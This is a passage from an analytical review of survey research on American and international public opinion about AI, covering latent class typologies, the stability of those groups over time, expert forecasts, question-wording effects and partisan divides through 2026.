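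The Pew data would be a good place to start. A standard one-scale model of the nine questions has 39 unknowns: 30 cut-points between answer options and nine numbers for how strongly each question reflects the scale. The four-class model has 123. With 5,255 respondents, the BIC adds a penalty of ln 5,255, or about 8.57 points, for each unknown, so the one-scale model, with 84 fewer unknowns, would have a penalty about 720 points smaller. It could fit the answers noticeably worse than the four-class model and still have a lower BIC. To have a lower BIC than the seven-class model, which has the lowest in the study, it would have to fit the answers better than the four-class model does.

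Those data cannot properly test the two-scale account, because the survey did not measure expected benefits separately. Bao and colleagues' ten questions about risks and benefits would allow a better test. If a two-scale model fitted their data better than five classes, "ambivalent" would be a convenient name for people who score high on both scales, not a separate type. If a hybrid model fitted best, and its classes still differed after the researchers allowed for degrees of risk and benefit, the case for types would be much stronger.

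Researchers should not rely on the BIC alone, since Lubke and Neale found that it can miss overlapping classes. They could also fit each model to half the respondents and test how well it predicts the other half's answers. They could also test the models on answers not used to build them, such as whether someone prefers retraining workers, taxing automation or pausing AI development. If class membership improved those predictions after accounting for people's risk and benefit scores, the classes would contain information that the scales lack.

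## Whether the groups last and whether they follow party lines

A typology describes opinion at the time of a survey, and people have had good reason to change their views on AI since the earliest of these surveys in 2020. Stability can mean that the same groups reappear in new data, that each group keeps its share of the population, that individuals stay in the same group, or that people fall into the same group when the questions are worded differently. A typology can be stable in one of these senses but not another, so each needs its own evidence.

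### Whether the same groups reappear

As with the Six Americas, researchers can show that the same groups have reappeared only by fitting a new model to new answers. No published study seems to have done this for AI, partly because pollsters keep changing their questions. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) analyses the August 2024 Pew survey that Rafe and colleagues used. It finds that three earlier Pew surveys do not allow a comparison over time, because six of the eight questions in its model did not appear in enough of them.

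The paper does compare average answers to single questions, but one of those averages is misleading. On whether people feel more excited or more concerned about AI, the average was 2.272 in 2021 and 2.274 in 2024. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 51% between those years. The averages fit these percentages only if "more excited" is coded as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally concerned and excited" as 3. With that coding, moving from "more excited" to "more concerned" raises the average, while moving from "equally concerned and excited" to "more concerned" lowers it. The shares giving the other two answers each fell by seven percentage points, so the changes cancelled out.

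*Will AI Take My Job?* reports that in Latin American surveys between 2017 and 2023, a group called the Disillusioned Pessimists was consistently the most afraid of losing jobs to AI. But economic gloom and distrust of institutions define this group, so its persistence is weak evidence about whether groups based on beliefs about AI would last.

### How far opinion has moved

Without repeated typologies, we can best judge whether the groups have kept their size by looking at how answers to individual questions have changed. Pew has asked the same question about excitement and concern about AI every year since 2021.

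| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The polling company Ipsos found the same timing in 32 countries, with a sudden shift in attitudes between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since (Social Science Research Council, *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026*, 2026).

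Overall concern has held steady since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Such shifts can make typologies outdated, because researchers often describe their groups by who belongs to them. For example, Rafe and colleagues found in the August 2024 data that adults under 30 were no more likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in the Extreme Alarm class, which may no longer be true.

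Beliefs about particular harms have not changed at the same rate as general concern. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while general concern rose by only one point. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. The pessimistic group in a typology based on work, such as Magistro's, could therefore grow while the groups in a typology based on general concern stayed the same size.

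Whether opinion looks stable also depends on which years are compared. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share barely differs between 2023 and 2026, but it rises sharply from 2025 to 2026. Pew's question shows nothing like Gallup's 2025 dip. Most of Gallup's respondents (52% in 2026) say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, so a modest loss of optimism could move many people out of this middle group without much change in what they believe.

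Gallup also asked whether AI performs better or worse than people at various tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share saying AI is worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of these people switched to saying AI is about as good as a person, rather than better. So Americans came to think somewhat more highly of AI's abilities, but their overall judgement of it was the same in 2026 as in 2023.

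### Whether individuals stay in their group

A group can stay the same size while many of its members leave and others replace them. The standard way to check whether members stay is latent transition analysis, which fits latent classes to repeated interviews with the same people and estimates how likely they are to move from each class to every other.

No transition analysis of beliefs about AI risk seems to exist. The nearest is *Profiles and transitions of psychological adaptation in AI-assisted Japanese language learning*, which sorted learners into three profiles at three points in a semester by how well they were adapting to AI tools. The moderate profile held 46.2% of learners at the first point and 46.6% at the second, but only 72.9% of its original members stayed. Its size barely changed because about 12.5% of all learners left it and 12.9% joined. The positive profile kept 84.6%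 of its members. These results concern a single course of study and not opinions about society, but they show that group sizes can stay stable while many individuals change groups.

The best evidence on whether individual Americans' views last comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,241 of them again in June and July. Their answers in the two interviews correlated at 0.64 on AI's likely impact on the United States over the next ten years, and at 0.55 on building data centres in their area.

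For comparison, people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month correlated at 0.66 over time, so their opinion of AI's impact was about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour. The short form of the Six Americas also had a correlation of 0.66, over only two to three weeks. By these standards, opinion about AI is not unusually unstable.

Even with a correlation of 0.64, many people could change groups between surveys. Suppose opinion follows a bell curve in both surveys and a researcher divides respondents into four equal groups, from least to most worried. About 56% of the people in each end group would be in the same group four months later, but only 33% in each middle group. Overall, 45% would stay in their group, compared with 25% if everyone moved at random.

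The average can move a lot while people keep roughly the same positions relative to one another, or stay still while individuals change their views. Annenberg's survey has something close to an example of each. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and the rise was almost the same (12.5 points) among people who answered both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed (42% and 39%), even though many individuals must have changed their answers.

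How much of this movement is real? Some people tick "somewhat negative" one month and "equal" the next without changing their minds. Two interviews cannot separate real change from this kind of error, but three can. If the error is equally large each time, and people's next move depends only on where they now stand, then

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If all three correlations were 0.64, the reliability would be 0.64 and nobody's true position would have moved relative to others'. If the first and third interviews correlated at only 0.50, the reliability would be about 0.82. People's true opinions would then correlate at 0.78 from one interview to the next, so some would really have changed.

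Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen have data that would allow this. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues interviewed an American sample six times between September 2024 and July 2025 about their use of generative AI and their attitudes to it. In a conference talk on the study, which had a sample of 1,007, Luther and Sarigül describe testing whether users come to see AI less as a tool and more as a "social actor". This would show whether people's basic idea of what AI is changes as they use it. It differs from Field's distinction between a tool and an agent that may escape control, since a person can treat a chatbot as a companion without fearing it.

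*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed a smaller panel of 114 people for more than a year and found that both their positive and their negative attitudes to AI declined, while their self-rated dependence on it rose. A single score from hostile to favourable could have missed both declines, because they would have offset each other.

Other projects called "longitudinal" do not follow individuals. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey excluded anyone who had taken part before, as *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) explains. This keeps earlier questions from influencing people's answers and makes the averages easier to compare, but it means researchers cannot tell who changed their mind.

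No longitudinal dataset currently tracks beliefs about work, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of Magistro's project. She plans to survey 2,000 people at a time to examine whether changes in the size of her belief types lead to matching changes in support for retraining or automation taxes. The summary does not specify whether the same 2,000 people will answer each time. If different people answer, the project could show that Substituters had become more common, but not whether people who became Substituters then changed their policy views.

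### Experts over time

In repeated surveys, AI researchers' expectations about capability have changed while their beliefs about danger have not. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5% both times. If expecting powerful AI sooner made researchers more afraid, that estimate should have risen. The two surveys did not sample the same people, so this compares only group averages.

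The Forecasting Research Institute has set up a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to question the same experts repeatedly. It could show whether experts who come to expect AGI sooner also raise their estimates of the danger. For now, the best evidence on how individuals' views change is the institute's 2023 debate, in which both camps ended eight weeks of argument with views close to those they started with. Field's short reading experiment also changed views little.

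The subjects that experts and enthusiasts discuss can change faster than their opinions. On LessWrong, an online forum founded by Yudkowsky, people have long debated how a superintelligent AI might escape control. Researchers used a text classifier to sort 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Posts about future superintelligence were classed as "abstract", and posts about misuse of existing systems as "tangible". The tangible share rose from 28.5% before the release to 39.5% after it. Most people who posted wrote both kinds, which suggests that one community shifted its attention, not that a new camp replaced an old one.

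That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the overlap depends on which posts are counted. Across all posts, 94% of authors appeared in both categories, but only 2.3% did when the count was limited to the posts the classifier sorted most confidently. Many of the apparent switches may come from posts that don't clearly belong to either category. Someone who writes about malware may also still worry about extinction.

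### What people take "AI" to mean

People may seem to move between groups even when their opinions haven't changed, if surveys ask about different things. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans evenly divided on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven gave 500 US adults the Ipsos statement in October 2025, then used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking of when they answered.

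Most people had judged AI by how it helped them personally, such as by finding information or saving time. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society, including job losses or surveillance.

| What respondents had in mind | Agree that benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about, but the data do not establish this because nobody assigned people to think about one thing or the other. People who already disliked AI may have been quicker to mention its effects on society, particularly when an interviewer asked them to explain a negative answer. Eom and colleagues provide better evidence because their respondents answered both questions, and they saw more risk for society than for themselves.

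If the wording effect is real, it can also make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose the share of people who consider society rose from 36% to 60%, while opinion within each group stayed the same. Agreement that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks would fall from about 51% to 43%. News about layoffs could cause such a drop just by changing what people think of when they read "AI".

The answer options also affect how common excitement appears to be. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 61% of adults agreed that they were anxious about the rise of AI and 48% agreed that they were excited about its possibilities, so at least 9% must have been both. In Pew's survey a few weeks earlier, only 9% were more excited than concerned, but another 37% were equally excited and concerned. Together these two groups make up 46%, close to Verasight's 48%. The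 two polls may therefore have found about the same share of excited people and differed only in whether they asked people to weigh their excitement against their concern.

Mixed feelings do not seem to be disappearing as AI becomes more familiar. The 2026 Ipsos survey found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness worldwide, and Ipsos concluded that the same people increasingly feel both. By contrast, the mixed group seen in New Zealand on climate change in 2009 did not reappear a decade later.

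### Party lines before 2026

People could also form stable views on AI by adopting their party's, as Converse's account of belief systems would predict. The United States is the obvious place to look for this because its parties already disagree sharply about climate change.

For several years there was little sign that the groups followed party lines. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict people's class in the 2024 Pew data from their party, ideology, age, sex, race, income, education and place of residence. Their model had a McFadden pseudo-R² of 0.025. This measure compares how probable people's actual classes are under the model with how probable they would be under one based only on the overall class sizes. A value so close to zero means that all these characteristics together hardly helped, though it can't be read as a percentage of variance explained.

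Compared with Democrats of the same ideology, Republicans had 1.20 times the odds of being in the Extreme Alarm class rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. But each step to the right on the ideology scale multiplied those odds by 0.90. A Republican two steps to the right of a Democrat would therefore have 0.97 times the Democrat's odds (1.20 × 0.90 × 0.90), which is practically no difference. The clearest political result was that people outside both parties had about twice the odds of Democrats of being Moderate Skeptics. The class profiles were also mostly similar in the two parties, so the same broad kinds of opinion existed in both.

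*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compares Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel from 2023 to 2025. Political ideology and choice of media predicted opinions of climate science and science in general much better than opinions of AI.

Although this alignment was weak, each party's level of concern changed over time. In 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. The share of Democrats who felt this way rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the two parties were level by 2025, although their views on regulation differed.

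Other 2025 surveys also found that the parties agreed on some questions and differed on others. Eom and colleagues found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI was mostly or very risky for society, but 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), reports that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to do more harm than good to the environment (37% against 28%), the economy (38% against 32%) and themselves (30% against 23%).

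### The parties in 2026

By 2026, the size of the partisan gap depended on the question. The best evidence for this is Annenberg's two surveys, in which mostly the same people answered the same questions.

| | Democrats, Feb.–Mar. | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, Feb.–Mar. | Republicans, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
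| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |

The parties differ by five points on whether AI will be bad for the country, but by 22 points on whether the government has regulated it enough. They did not move apart between the two surveys. Opposition to data centres, the topic on which opinion changed most, grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

The parties differ more on some specific harms than on AI's overall impact. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, and 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected it to be bad for jobs. In the earlier survey, 57% of each party expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. Democrats were more pessimistic about jobs, whereas Borwein and colleagues had found in 2023 that Substituters leaned Republican.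 The surveys asked different questions, but if the party more worried about jobs can change within three years, a typology should not treat party as a fixed trait of its groups.

Polls differ on how far apart Democrats and Republicans are on the pace of AI development. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said so in a late September AP-NORC poll. Because the two polls used different panels and questions, they don't establish that Republicans became less concerned as the November midterm elections approached. To confirm such a change, one pollster would have to ask the same question twice.

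A 22-point gap also reflects a weak relationship between party and opinion. If the parties are the same size, the correlation is about 0.23, so party accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. Majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast, so "too fast" would be the best guess for a person's answer whichever party they belonged to.

Voters had not decided which party to trust on AI either. In April, 51% of voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle it better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% Republicans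 more, and 39% neither.

### Will AI become a party issue?

Magistro and her co-authors think politicians could easily turn beliefs about AI's economic effects into a partisan dispute. The gaps on regulation and the environment support this view, because the parties had settled positions on both subjects long before AI. A Democrat can want more regulation of a powerful industry without having a particular view of AI. Rivalry with China could also divide the parties. Goddard notes that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries.

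The case that AI cuts across parties rests on the views Democrats and Republicans still have in common. Labow reports that similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. Republicans remain the group most willing to trust companies to use AI responsibly, which fits the usual party pattern on trust in business. But according to Gallup, their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

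On present evidence, Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about what to do about AI than about whether it is dangerous. People can apply their party's existing positions to AI without changing what they fear, so the gaps on regulation do not show that the parties have developed opposing worldviews about AI. Opposing worldviews would also require disagreement about what AI can do and how it could go wrong, which few of these polls cover. All of the polls predate the midterms, so they cannot show whether the campaign or its result changed people's views.

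Part of the gap may also reflect who is in power. Questions about whether the government has done too little, or whether AI is moving too fast, invite people to judge the current administration, and only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Republicans' concern fell between 2023 and 2025, as their party regained the presidency. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Democrats' concern rose most between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. The next change in the president's party will provide a clearer test. If Republicans then become the more worried party again, the present gap will have reflected trust in the government more than beliefs about AI.
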